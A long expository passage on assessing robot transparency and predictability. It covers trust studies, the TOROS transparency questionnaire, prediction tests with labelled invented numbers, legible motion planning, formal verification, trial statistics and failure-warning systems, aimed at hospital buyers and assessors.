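Robinette and colleagues found that people stopped following their robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some participants followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, The Christian Science Monitor reports. A hospital can't have its robot make mistakes in a fire to keep staff alert, but it can use training to show them the robot's real failures in the situations where they will rely on it. A failure in an unrelated task seems to teach people little.

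A robot can also report its uncertainty. Du and colleagues cite two studies of automated cars in which drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty understood its limits better. Those drivers also trusted the car more, so an assessor needs to check separately that they took over when the car was uncertain.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests building an error limit into the robot's software. After repeated errors, the robot would check its work, ask a human to confirm, or fall back on a safer option. This doesn't depend on people noticing the errors and interpreting them correctly. The paper proposes the limit to strengthen trust, because it found that people grew less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors. The limit would also protect people who trust the robot too much, but only when the robot detects its errors, and it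 will miss some.

The most reliable protection is probably a source of information that the robot does not control. If a care robot says that a patient has already had her tablets, the nurse should be able to check the medication record, and the robot should say where to find it. Telling staff to be sceptical is easier, but it relies on scepticism that many participants in these experiments didn't show.

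### A questionnaire about how transparent a robot seems

Makers who claim that people understand their robot often support the claim with ratings. The most carefully developed questionnaire for this purpose is the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), by Angelopoulos and colleagues. People rate their agreement with each of its 26 statements from 1 to 7. The statements form three groups, called factors.

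| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me" |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions" |
| Predictability | 9 | "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions" |

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. They began with 64 statements and showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. There were eight versions of the pictures, with the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability each either high or low. The researchers grouped statements that people tended to answer alike, and dropped those that were redundant or did not clearly fit a group.

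They then translated the remaining 26 statements into German and Italian. In the second experiment, 901 people responded to the statements in English, German or Italian after watching a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving in a more or a less transparent way. The three factors fitted the answers better than a single factor in every language, though the fit was weaker in German. The more transparent robot scored much better on all three factors.

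Almost all the statements about illegibility are negative, so that factor might have reflected just the negative wording. The researchers tested this with a model that sorted the statements only by whether they were positive or negative, and it fitted poorly. They recommend reporting three separate scores instead of a total. An assessor should also avoid comparing average scores between languages, because people who perceive a robot in the same way may respond to some statements differently in German and in Italian.

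TOROS measures perceived transparency well, at least among onlookers. Participants saw pictures or a video online and did not interact with a robot in person. The researchers checked the scores against trust and acceptance, but not against correct predictions. In the first experiment, the overall score correlated at 0.68 with trust in the robot's performance, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some correlation is expected if transparency produces trust, but people may also give high transparency ratings to any robot they trust.

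The first experiment gives a clearer reason for caution about the predictability score, because the robot's explanations affected the score more than its predictable behaviour did. After allowing for the other influences, making the robot more predictable accounted for about 7% of the variation in the score, while making it explain itself better accounted for about 12%. The explanations may have helped people foresee what the robot would do, but ratings cannot show whether they did.

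Wortham and colleagues measured both whether people said they understood the robot's objective and how accurate their descriptions were, and the two did not always rise together. Among people who watched the video, the diagram raised accuracy by 1.53 points but hardly changed how many said they understood the objective. Among those who saw the robot itself, the diagram raised both. With the diagram, 89% of this group said they understood the objective, but their descriptions averaged 3.52 out of 6.

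### Asking people what the robot will do next

To test understanding, an assessor can stop a recording just before the robot acts, ask people what it will do, and compare their answers with what it did. A sound test takes five steps:

1. Record the robot in scenes that the stakeholders will meet. Include scenes that the explanation doesn't mention and some in which the robot makes a mistake.
2. Recruit people from the stakeholder group who took no part in designing the robot. Give half of them, chosen at random, the explanation.
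3. Stop each recording before the robot acts. Ask what it will do next, with a fixed list of answers, and how sure the person is.
4. Score the answers against what the robot did.
5. Compare the two halves with each other and with guessing.

This test mainly measures whether people can anticipate the robot, which they can sometimes do without knowing its reasons, as with the heavy truck that can't stop at once. To test whether they have understood a reason, the assessor should also ask what would have happened without it, for example "Would the robot have slowed down if the corridor had been empty?" The correct answer has to come from replaying the scene without the person, since otherwise the assessor would only be checking whether people believe the maker.

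The following numbers are invented. A hospital tests a delivery robot that tells people "I slow down for people in my way". The hospital recruits 120 visitors, and 60 of them hear the explanation. All of them watch the same 20 clips and predict whether the robot will slow down, keep its speed or turn aside. In 14 clips the robot works properly. In the other six it fails to recognise someone on crutches or in a wheelchair and keeps its speed.

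| Measure (invented numbers) | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOROS predictability score, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.3 | +1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) |
| How sure people were of their answers | 58% | 74% | +16 points (11 to 21) |
| Correct predictions, all 20 clips | 11.0 | 11.2 | +0.2 (−0.7 to 1.1) |
| Correct predictions, 14 clips without mistakes | 8.6 | 9.6 | +1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
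| Correct predictions, 6 clips with mistakes | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.4) |

Visitors who heard no explanation predicted correctly 55% of the time and were 58% sure of their answers, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Those who heard the explanation were right 56% of the time but 74% sure. The explanation may have added up to about one correct answer in 20, or none. With only the ratings, the maker could report that its explanation makes the robot much more predictable, which the predictions don't support.

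The last two rows show why the total score hardly changed. The explanation helped visitors predict what the robot would do when it worked properly, but misled them when it made a mistake. Visitors who had heard the explanation correctly predicted an average of 1.6 of the robot's six mistakes, fewer than the two expected from random guessing. They had learned that the robot slows down for people, so they wrongly expected it to slow down for a man on crutches.

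The assessor should conclude that the explanation makes visitors feel they can predict the robot without making them better at it overall, and that it makes them less careful in the situations where the robot is most likely to hurt someone. The assessor should report the clips with mistakes separately, because their share of the test doesn't reflect how often the robot fails on the ward. The assessor should not conclude that the explanation is false. The robot may well slow down for everyone it recognises, and the earlier tests of faithfulness check whether that is its real reason.

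The maker should first improve how the robot recognises people on crutches and in wheelchairs. Until then, the explanation has to mention this failure, for example, "I slow down for people I recognise, but I often miss people on crutches or in wheelchairs". The hospital should test the new wording on different visitors with different clips. If the predictions improve but the ratings fall, it should keep the new wording.

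## Helping people anticipate the next movement

Most people who meet a robot get no explanation and have to judge it by how it moves. A nurse who sees a delivery robot coming towards her wants to know which side it will pass on. A worker beside a robot arm wants to know which box it will pick up before he reaches for the same one. Designers can help by changing how the robot moves or by adding a signal, such as a light.

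### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which suits an observer who knows the goal, from legible motion, which helps one who doesn't. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side. Someone who has asked for the left cup expects the arm to go straight to it. A colleague who didn't hear the request can't tell which cup it is reaching for until the hand is close. If the arm first swings out to the left, she can tell sooner, but the person who asked may wonder what it is doing. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

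Probabilities make the difference exact. The most predictable path has the highest P(path | goal), the probability an observer would give the path if she knew the goal. The most legible path has the highest P(goal | path), the probability she gives the true goal after watching. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | path) is proportional to P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal was before the robot moved. If she knew the goal was the left cup, she would expect a straight reach for it. But the first half of that reach would suit the right cup almost as well, so at that point she still gives the left cup a probability of about one half.

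Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the conflict disappears when an efficient path to the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. If a robot halfway along a corridor can only be going to one end or the other, people can tell which from its first metre of movement.

### An observer who expects short paths

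To calculate these probabilities, a designer needs a model of the observer. The usual model assumes that she expects the robot to reach its goal efficiently. Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, treat shorter paths as more efficient. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, treat a movement as more efficient when its squared speed, summed over time, is lower, which also penalises uneven speed.

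With path length as the cost, each possible goal G has a detour:

detour(G) = distance travelled so far + shortest distance from here to G − shortest distance from the start to G

This is how much further than necessary the robot will have gone if it is heading for G and takes the shortest way from now on. The observer's probability for G is then

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−detour(G)) / (the sum of P × exp(−detour) over all goals)

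A large detour makes a goal improbable, because a robot going there would hardly have come this way.

A robot starts at (0, 0) and is going to A at (3, 4), but an observer thinks it is equally likely to be going to B at (−3, 4). Both goals are 5 metres from the start.

Suppose the robot drives one metre straight towards A. Its detour for A is 0. It is now 4.82 metres from B, so its detour for B is 1 + 4.82 − 5 = 0.82. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.82) is 0.44, the observer gives A a probability of 1 / 1.44, or about 69%.

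If the robot instead drives one metre sideways, to (1, 0), the detours are 0.47 for A and 1.66 for B, and the exponentials are 0.62 and 0.19. A's probability is 0.62 / 0.81, or about 77%. It still has 4.47 metres to go, so the whole trip is about 9% longer than the straight one.

A legibility score sums this up for a whole path. It averages the probability of the true goal over the journey and gives early moments more weight, because a correct guess is of little use once the robot has arrived:

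legibility = (sum of weight × P(true goal | path so far)) / (sum of weights)

The table uses weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the first four metres.

| | Straight to A | One metre sideways, then to A |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) after 1 metre | 69% | 77% |
| P(A) after 2 metres | 86% | 88% |
| P(A) after 3 metres | 96% | 95% |
| P(A) after 4 metres | 99% | 98% |
| Legibility score | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Length of the trip | 5 m | 5.47 m |

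The sideways start scores only a little higher, and from the third metre the straight path is slightly clearer. On the straight path, the observer reaches 77% after about 1.4 metres. At 0.8 metres per second, she therefore reaches that level half a second sooner with the sideways start, but the robot arrives 0.6 seconds later. A second metre sideways is an even worse trade-off, because it raises the probability after two metres only from 88% to 91% and makes the trip 22% longer than the straight one.

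### What people guess from part of a movement

The model describes an imaginary observer, so researchers also test paths on real people by showing them the beginning of a movement and asking where the robot is going. *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, a 2022 paper, does this with videos that stop after 25%, 50% and 75% of the path, and measures legibility by the share of correct guesses.

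Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, ran such a test with 132 people, who watched videos of a simulated restaurant robot delivering something to one of two customers. Each participant saw the scene from a customer's seat and answered "me", "the person on the side" or "not sure" after each of the first three quarters of the path. The test compared paths from an ordinary planner with an equal number from a planner that avoided paths resembling the one to the wrong customer. Answers after the first quarter counted most toward the score.

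The confidence interval for the score was 0.75 to 0.85 with the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 with the ordinary one. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage came entirely from the first half of the path. In the third quarter the planners did about equally well, much as the straight path catches up in the worked example. Amirian and colleagues had hoped for a score of at least 0.8 and conclude that their planner's paths are legible but not highly legible.

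A robot's goal is harder to predict when there are more possible goals. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), people watched a robot arm reach for one of 20 objects and ranked their five best guesses after each part of the movement. They were more certain in a scene with fewer objects, where two different legible planners did about equally well. A maker who demonstrates a legible arm with two blocks on an empty table is therefore showing an easier case than a cluttered scene.

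### Working with the robot and correcting it

A correct guess about a robot's next movement is only useful if it helps people do something. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared with a robot, made the work more fluent, and increased trust and comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) summarises a related experiment in which people had to act on their guess about the robot's goal. The participants preferred legible motion to the most efficient path and to motion that only avoided obstacles.

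Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robots that a person and software steer together. The user pushes a joystick, and the software predicts which object she wants and helps her reach it. If the help is ambiguous, she can't tell whether the prediction is right, so she keeps steering. Liu and colleagues made the assisting movement show which object the software had predicted, and measured the effect.

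In a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together, each trial paused halfway and participants had to say which object the software had inferred. With ordinary help, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. With legible help, they were right in 96% or 99%, depending on its strength. In a second experiment, 15 people steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible help reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

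That trade-off suits someone who finds a joystick tiring, but not a production line. Some participants in the simulation also found the strongest setting too assertive, although it was the clearest. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software has high confidence in a wrong guess. They warn that legible, assertive help could make that guess more conspicuous and harder for the user to ignore.

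Legible motion helped people less when they supervised a robot and corrected its mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each watch 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and push the arm onto the right course when necessary. The arm moved predictably, legibly or misleadingly, and would have succeeded without correction in either 25% or 75% of trials.

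How the arm moved had no significant effect on how well people judged whether it needed correcting, but its competence did:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People were stricter with the good robot than with the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the good robot and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. The researchers also found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections.

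With only ten people in each of the six conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The type of failure may matter too. In half of the planned failures, the arm was heading for a bare spot near the correct hole. Legible motion helps an observer distinguish between the goals she considers possible, and she is unlikely to consider a spot beside the hole.

Legible motion did have one effect that matters for robots that learn from corrections. Such robots may treat a harder push as a sign of a more precise correction. The link between force and precision was significantly weaker for a robot that performed poorly and moved legibly than for one that performed poorly and moved predictably.

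### Showing which side the robot will take

A person walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know whether it will pass on her left or her right. Its destination is usually obvious or irrelevant to her. The formula still applies if "left" and "right" replace the goals.

Goyal and colleagues compared the two approaches with 45 people, who walked up and down a hallway putting stickers on a pad at each end while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination. They also rated the robot as more competent and the encounter as less demanding. The advantage was clearest when the robot kept updating the side as the person moved.

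In a study of distraction with another 45 people, legible motion still helped participants walk smoothly when they were not fully attentive, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. An assessor who used only a questionnaire could have missed the benefit.

The model represents inattention by dividing every detour by a number, λ. In the worked example λ is 1. Raising it to 2 lowers the observer's probability for A after one metre from 69% to 60% on the straight path, and from 77% to 64% after the sideways start. As λ grows, both probabilities approach 50%, until she can infer almost nothing from any movement.

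### When the robot has the wrong observer in mind

The observer in the formula is a model made by the designers. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, note that researchers often build such models by hand from intuition, and propose learning them from people's guesses about example movements. Their experiments used scores from existing hand-made models in place of people's guesses, so they show that the method can learn an observer model, but not that the learned model resembles a human observer.

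An observer may also know different things from the robot. Persiani and Hellström argue that a robot has to plan for what the observer believes about it and its task, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. When the cleaning robot takes its detour to ward B, a nurse who doesn't know that the shorter routes are blocked will conclude that it is going somewhere else. The robot can help by telling her what blocks those routes, since changing the shape of its path won't help much.

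Where the observer stands also matters. In the worked example, an observer far to the right, level with the robot's starting point and looking towards it, would see the robot's one-metre sideways move bring it slightly nearer but hardly shift it across her view. A and B would also appear almost in line. Wallkötter and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which projects the path and the goals onto the observer's view and calculates legibility there. Amirian and colleagues ignore any part of the path outside an assumed 120-degree field of view and add a penalty if the robot leaves it.

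When several people are watching a robot, a path that makes its goal clear to one may mislead another. Amirian and colleagues cite a restaurant study in which paths tailored to one customer helped that customer but could make the robot's movements harder for others to interpret. Yammanuru and colleagues score how clearly a path shows the goal to each observer, based on the part that observer can see, then weight the scores and look for the path with the best total. Giving an observer a negative weight favours paths that hide the goal from that person, which a maker may want for the security reasons discussed earlier.

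A hospital would have to choose the weights, and a weighted total can hide a bad result for one person. If a robot's path is clear to nine members of staff but misleads a patient on crutches, its total may still look good. The assessor should ask for the lowest score as well as the total.

The porter who sent the robot to A already knows where it is going, so an exaggerated swing looks like a fault to him. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one. In their experiments with untrained people, legibility increased within the limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people grew significantly less confident that they knew the goal. The formula doesn't predict this, because its score keeps rising as the path swings further from the wrong goal.

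### Learned policies with adjustable legibility

A planner can include legibility in the score it gives each path, but a learned policy has no such score, so recent methods build legibility into training. Most of these methods use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, gave the policy a setting that ranges from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). They generated many curved paths to each goal, ranked them by how early they revealed the goal, and trained one model to generate a path with a requested rank and another to turn the path into robot actions. At the highest setting, the policy did about as well as an earlier method that always aims for the most legible motion.

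In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automate the choice between legible and efficient motion. They draw an ellipse around the space between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly, and otherwise it takes an efficient path. They leave the original policy unchanged and train two small add-ons, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth. They report clearer motion in ambiguous scenes and no loss of efficiency in the others.

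Switching like this makes sense, since Liu and colleagues' results suggest that maximum clarity isn't always welcome. But both diffusion methods were tested in simulation, and both papers measured legibility geometrically, for example by how far the robot stayed from the wrong goal. A buyer should ask for tests in which people guess the robot's goal. Both methods also require the positions of the possible goals, so a robot that tidies a kitchen on spoken instructions would first need a list of everything an onlooker might think it was reaching for.

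### Is a signal better than a special movement?

Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn against overengineering and write that it is often better for a robot to signal or say what it will do next than to convey this through a specially chosen path. They cite no evidence, but there are good reasons to take the claim seriously. A robot can signal a turn before it starts to move, and signalling doesn't lengthen its route. It can also communicate things that no path can, such as "I am waiting for the lift".

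The experiments on displays and speech described earlier offer indirect support, because both kinds of signal helped people understand what a robot was doing. But the experiments did not compare these signals with legible motion or test whether people could predict the robot's next movement.

Liu and colleagues make the case for motion. A separate display needs extra hardware and forces the user to divide her attention between the arm and the screen. Amirian and colleagues mention experiments with projected arrows, flashing lights and sounds, and caution that these may not suit every robot or setting. Each type of signal has its own weakness:

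| Means | What it can show | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | The goal or passing side, once the robot is moving | The observer has a poor view or isn't watching |
| Light | A turn or a stop, before it begins | People don't know what the colour or flashing means |
| Path projected on the floor | The route for the next few metres | Bright light washes it out, or a crowd covers the floor |
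| Speech | The next action and the reason for it | The ward is noisy, or the listener is deaf or speaks another language |
| Display on a vehicle | Whether the vehicle intends to stop | The pedestrian is too far away to read it, or can't tell whom it addresses |

Any of these signals can also be wrong. If a car's display reads "stopping" and the plan then changes, a pedestrian who trusted the display is worse off than one who watched the wheels. The signal should therefore come from the same plan that controls the motors and change whenever that plan does. An assessor can check this by counting how often the robot does something other than what it just signalled.

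The roadmap's advice is sound for discrete events such as turning, reversing or setting off, especially where people already know the signal from cars. It is less convincing for two parties passing in a corridor. The best side to pass on may change from one second to the next, and the robot has to move to one side anyway, so it can easily do so early and clearly. To find out what works best for a particular robot, a hospital could test ordinary and legible motion, each with and without a signal. It should record how early people correctly guess the robot's next movement and how often they stop or step the wrong way.

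### Do people prefer robots on fixed paths?

In their roadmap, Araiza-Illan and colleagues also claim, again without giving a source, that end users in warehouses and factories typically prefer robots on fixed paths. This is plausible for people who work beside the same robot every day, because once they have learned its route, they only have to anticipate when it will come and whether it will stop.

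A fixed route doesn't help a visitor who has never seen it predict the robot's movement, unless the hospital paints it on the floor. A painted line shows the robot's route, as a projected path does, and stays visible when the robot is switched off. It doesn't show which branch the robot will take at a junction, but a turn signal can.

Fixed paths also have a drawback. When a robot that can only stop meets a bed in a narrow corridor, somebody has to move the bed. Goyal and colleagues' walkers did best with a robot that kept adjusting its passing side, which a robot on a fixed line can't do. This doesn't refute the claim, because the study compared ways of showing intent, and its walkers were not warehouse staff with months of experience.

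It also matters who the "end users" are. A manager may like fixed paths because they are easy to approve, while a picker may dislike waiting behind a stationary cart. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that factory owners and assembly workers may differ sharply in how much they trust a robot. A buyer should let the people who share the floor work with both modes for several shifts before asking which they prefer, and should also count blocked aisles and near misses. The answer may differ within one building. Marked lanes could suit a basement service corridor that the same porters use every day, while a robot in a crowded outpatient hall will probably need to steer around people and show them which side it will pass on.

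## Forecasting behaviour in situations not yet seen

A robot's turn signal or legible path helps a nurse anticipate what it will do in the next few seconds. A hospital that plans to send its delivery robot to a rehabilitation ward next month needs to predict how it will behave on a floor it has never crossed, among patients who use crutches, walking frames and wheelchairs. The hospital can use a mathematical proof about the robot's decision software, simulations, trial statistics, and the robot's own warnings that it is about to fail. Each supports a forecast only under certain assumptions, which may not hold on the new ward.

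### Proving what the decision software will do

Formal verification is a proof that a program always meets a stated requirement. In model checking, a common method, a tool works through every state the program can reach. Suppose the robot's decision software receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether a person is within two metres, whether the path is clear, whether the battery is low, and whether an operator has pressed stop. An engineer specifies that the robot must never exceed 0.3 metres per second when a person is within two metres. The tool tries all 16 combinations of inputs in every state the software can be in. If the requirement fails anywhere, the tool reports the steps that lead to the failure. For example, it might show that when the battery is low, the robot hurries past a patient to reach its charger. Hundreds of trials could miss this because few would combine a nearly empty battery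 with a patient in the way.

The proof also holds on the new ward, since it covers every input the software could receive there. But it doesn't show that those inputs are correct. In the collision described earlier, the software classed a man on crutches as a parked trolley. The robot would still have hit him even if engineers had correctly proved that it slows down for people. The engineer also has to make sure that the model in the tool matches the program on the robot.

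Writing a requirement can be harder than checking that a system meets it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, reported that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a tool to check, and that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. They also argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Even if the speed is the same, the forecasts differ, because the first car will speed every time it takes that road and the second only in an emergency.

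*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that complete assurance may be impossible when a system has a very large number of possible inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no tool can test a camera-based policy on every image. Engineers can instead place a simple guard between the learned policy and the wheels, and prove that the guard limits the speed whenever a distance sensor detects something close. Provided the sensor works, the hospital then knows how fast the robot can move near an obstacle, but not which way it will turn.

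### Simulations and "what would you do if …?"

IEEE 7001 calls for a function at level 4 for users that answers "what would you do if …?" A maker can build one by running the robot's own software in a simulation. If a patient asks "what would you do if I fell down?", the simulator places a fallen person in a model of her room, generates the camera images and distance readings, and feeds them to the robot's policy. It repeats this with the person in different positions. Suppose the robot calls for help in 184 of 200 simulated falls and drives past in the other 16, all of them falls behind the bed. The patient learns more from this result than from the sentence "I would call for help", which a language model could write without running a simulation.

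A simulation shows what one version of the software does with artificial inputs. To treat the result as a forecast, the hospital has to assume that the simulator's images, physics and people are close enough to those on the ward. If they are not, the robot may do worse in the simulator than on the ward. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, suspected that unfamiliar simulated images had weakened the vision of the driving model Alpamayo. The robot may also do better in the simulator, if simulated patients never change direction.

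The hospital can check the simulator by running the same scenes in simulation and on the real robot. It should count how many of the real failures the simulator predicted, because overall agreement means little when failures are rare. If the robot fails in 5 of 100 real trials, a simulator that predicts no failures is right in 95 trials but misses all 5 failures.

The choice of scenes to simulate matters as much as their realism. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports a study that reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If the simulations are accurate, this is good evidence that the software avoids many deadly human mistakes. But a collection of human crashes is unlikely to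 reveal mistakes that only software would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian under the car because the program wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Trials on the real robot avoid the problem of artificial inputs. Suppose the hospital runs 300 trials in which a person steps into the robot's path, and the robot stops in time in all of them. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials don't influence one another, the probability of this result is

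(1 − p)^300

With p at 1%, this comes to 0.049, so a robot that fails once in 100 encounters would get through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
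|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate just under 1% may still be too high, because if the robot meets 200 people a day, it could fail to stop for nearly two of them. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 290 of them took place on dry floors and 10 on wet ones, only those 10 trials are evidence about wet floors, and the failure rate there could be as high as 26%. If every trial used the same healthy porter in the same corridor, the hospital has learned hardly anything about how the robot will behave around a patient with a walking frame.

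The hospital also has to know how many trials there were in total. A robot that fails in 1% of trials will complete about one in 20 series of 300 trials without a failure. A maker who restarts the series after each failure will therefore eventually get one with no failures. An assessor should ask the maker to fix the number of trials in advance and report every series.

### How learned policies react to changed scenes and wording

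It is hard to say which conditions are "like those tested" for a learned policy, because its behaviour may depend on details that seem irrelevant to people. Shi and colleagues examined this by covering parts of the camera image. When they replaced the target object with background, π0.5's success rate fell by an average of 76 percentage points across their simulated tests. This is unsurprising, since a robot can't easily pick up an object that is missing from its camera image.

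OpenVLA's results are more worrying. Its success rate fell by 48 points when the researchers hid the target object, but by 69 points when they hid the robot's own body. Hiding the background also lowered average success for every model they tested. A buyer's robot arm might therefore fail after a change as minor as a new gripper cover or a different tablecloth, though these changes are less drastic than blanking out part of the image. Shi and colleagues cite other work, including studies from 2025 and 2026, that found VLAs sensitive to distracting objects and changed backgrounds.

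The effects of rewording an instruction are no easier to forecast. When Shi and colleagues replaced "moka pot" with "frypan" in an instruction, success fell from 75% to 30%, but other replacements had little effect. A lower score isn't necessarily bad, since a robot that follows the new instruction should stop doing the old task. But a user can't tell in advance whether a particular change will redirect the robot, make it fail or make no difference.

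All these results come from simulated tabletop tasks, and masked images can't show how a policy performs in glare or darkness. A hospital whose corridors get low sun in winter should run trials at that time of day. It should change one condition at a time and count the trials for each condition separately. Thirty trials in low sun without a failure put the failure rate in that light below 9.5%, however many trials took place at noon.

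### A robot that warns when it is about to fail

Araiza-Illan and colleagues argue that predictability can make up for lower performance, so a robot doesn't have to succeed everywhere if it can detect when it is failing. They compare two localisation systems, which estimate where a robot or vehicle is. One is right 99% of the time but never warns of its errors, while the other is right only 90% of the time but flags 99% of its failures.

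The comparison leaves out false alarms. The table assumes that the warning system also raises one on 5% of its correct estimates.

| Out of 10,000 position estimates | Silent system | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warning | 9,900 | 8,550 |
| Correct, but with a false alarm | 0 | 450 |
| Wrong, with a warning | 0 | 990 |
| Wrong, no warning | 100 | 10 |

The warning system cuts undetected errors from 1% to 0.1%. But if the robot stops at every warning, it stops for 990 + 450 = 1,440 of the 10,000 estimates, or 14.4% of the time. In a ten-hour shift, a robot with the silent system would drive for six minutes with a wrong position and no warning. With the warning system, it would do so for only 36 seconds but would stand still for 86 minutes. False alarms account for only 27 of those minutes, so the maker would gain more from improving the localisation than from improving the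 alarm.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. An autonomous truck with a wrong position estimate can kill someone in a second, so long delays may be acceptable. For a robot that carries clean sheets at walking pace, the silent system and a reliable bumper might be better. Stopping also has to be safe, which it isn't if the robot blocks a fire door or has to keep moving to stay upright. Araiza-Illan and colleagues believe that the warning system would be far more useful in many applications, but that the silent one is much more likely to get its developers a top publication. If they are right, buyers can't rely on published accuracy scores to find the robot they need.

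The forecast for the new ward depends on whether the 99% detection rate holds there. Even if the warning system is still right 90% of the time, it has fewer undetected errors than the silent system only if it flags more than 90% of its failures. To support a claim of at least 99%, a maker needs about 300 failures, all of them flagged, by the same arithmetic as for the trials. The errors may also cluster. An average of 36 seconds per shift could come from one long stretch beside the same glass wall, where the robot is lost every day and gives no warning.

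Warning systems for more complicated behaviour can fall well short of these figures. The best monitor Yu and colleagues tested on driving plans flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths (78%) and raised false alarms on 20% of the safe ones. At those rates, a robot that is right 90% of the time would make undetected errors 2.2% of the time, more than the silent system, and would stop about a quarter of the time. Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate, and the monitor checked for plans that contradicted the car's stated reasons, not for danger in general. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume a 99% detection rate without seeing the failures used to measure it.

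### Updates and continued learning

All of this evidence comes from one version of the software. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that over-the-air updates can significantly change how a vehicle drives. If an update changes the hospital's robot this much, the 300 trials are no longer reliable evidence of how it will behave.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies after a change depends on the type of policy. If an engineer changes one fixed rule, she can rerun the model checker to show that the requirement still holds. After retraining a learned policy, the maker can feed recorded inputs to the old and new versions, list the scenes in which their commands differ, and concentrate new trials there. This takes less work than repeating every trial, but it can't find differences in scenes that nobody recorded, so some of the new trials should take place in scenes outside the recordings.

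If the robot keeps learning after delivery, the policy can change while the hospital is still testing it. At 20 trials a day, a series of 300 takes 15 days, and a policy that updates every night will have changed 14 times before the last trial. Chance and colleagues observe that most standards assume that a system's requirements are complete before it goes into service. For systems whose functions change in use, they call for monitoring during operation and continuous certification, but they acknowledge the unsolved problem of how to define correct behaviour for the monitor. A simpler solution for a hospital is to forbid learning on the ward. The maker can collect data from the robot, retrain the policy elsewhere and deliver the result as an ordinary update with its own tests.

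People's behaviour can also change in response to robots, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues list predicting it among the questions that deserve more attention. Staff who learn that a delivery robot always stops may start stepping out closer in front of it than anyone did in the trials. The failure rate measured in those trials would then no longer apply, even though the robot's software hasn't changed.

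### Putting a forecast together

Safety engineers use a structured argument called an assurance case, which can combine these kinds of evidence. Porter and colleagues stress that later evidence can defeat the reasons it gives for a claim, so it should be easy to see what would defeat them. Part of the argument for the rehabilitation ward might look like this invented example.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it on the new ward |
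|---|---|---|
| The robot slows down once it has detected a person | Proof about the decision software | An update to that software |
| It detects people on crutches | 300 trials with crutches, no failures | Wheelchairs, wet floors or low sun |
| It gets through the double doors without hitting anyone | Simulation, checked against 30 real passages | Doors that close faster than the simulated ones |
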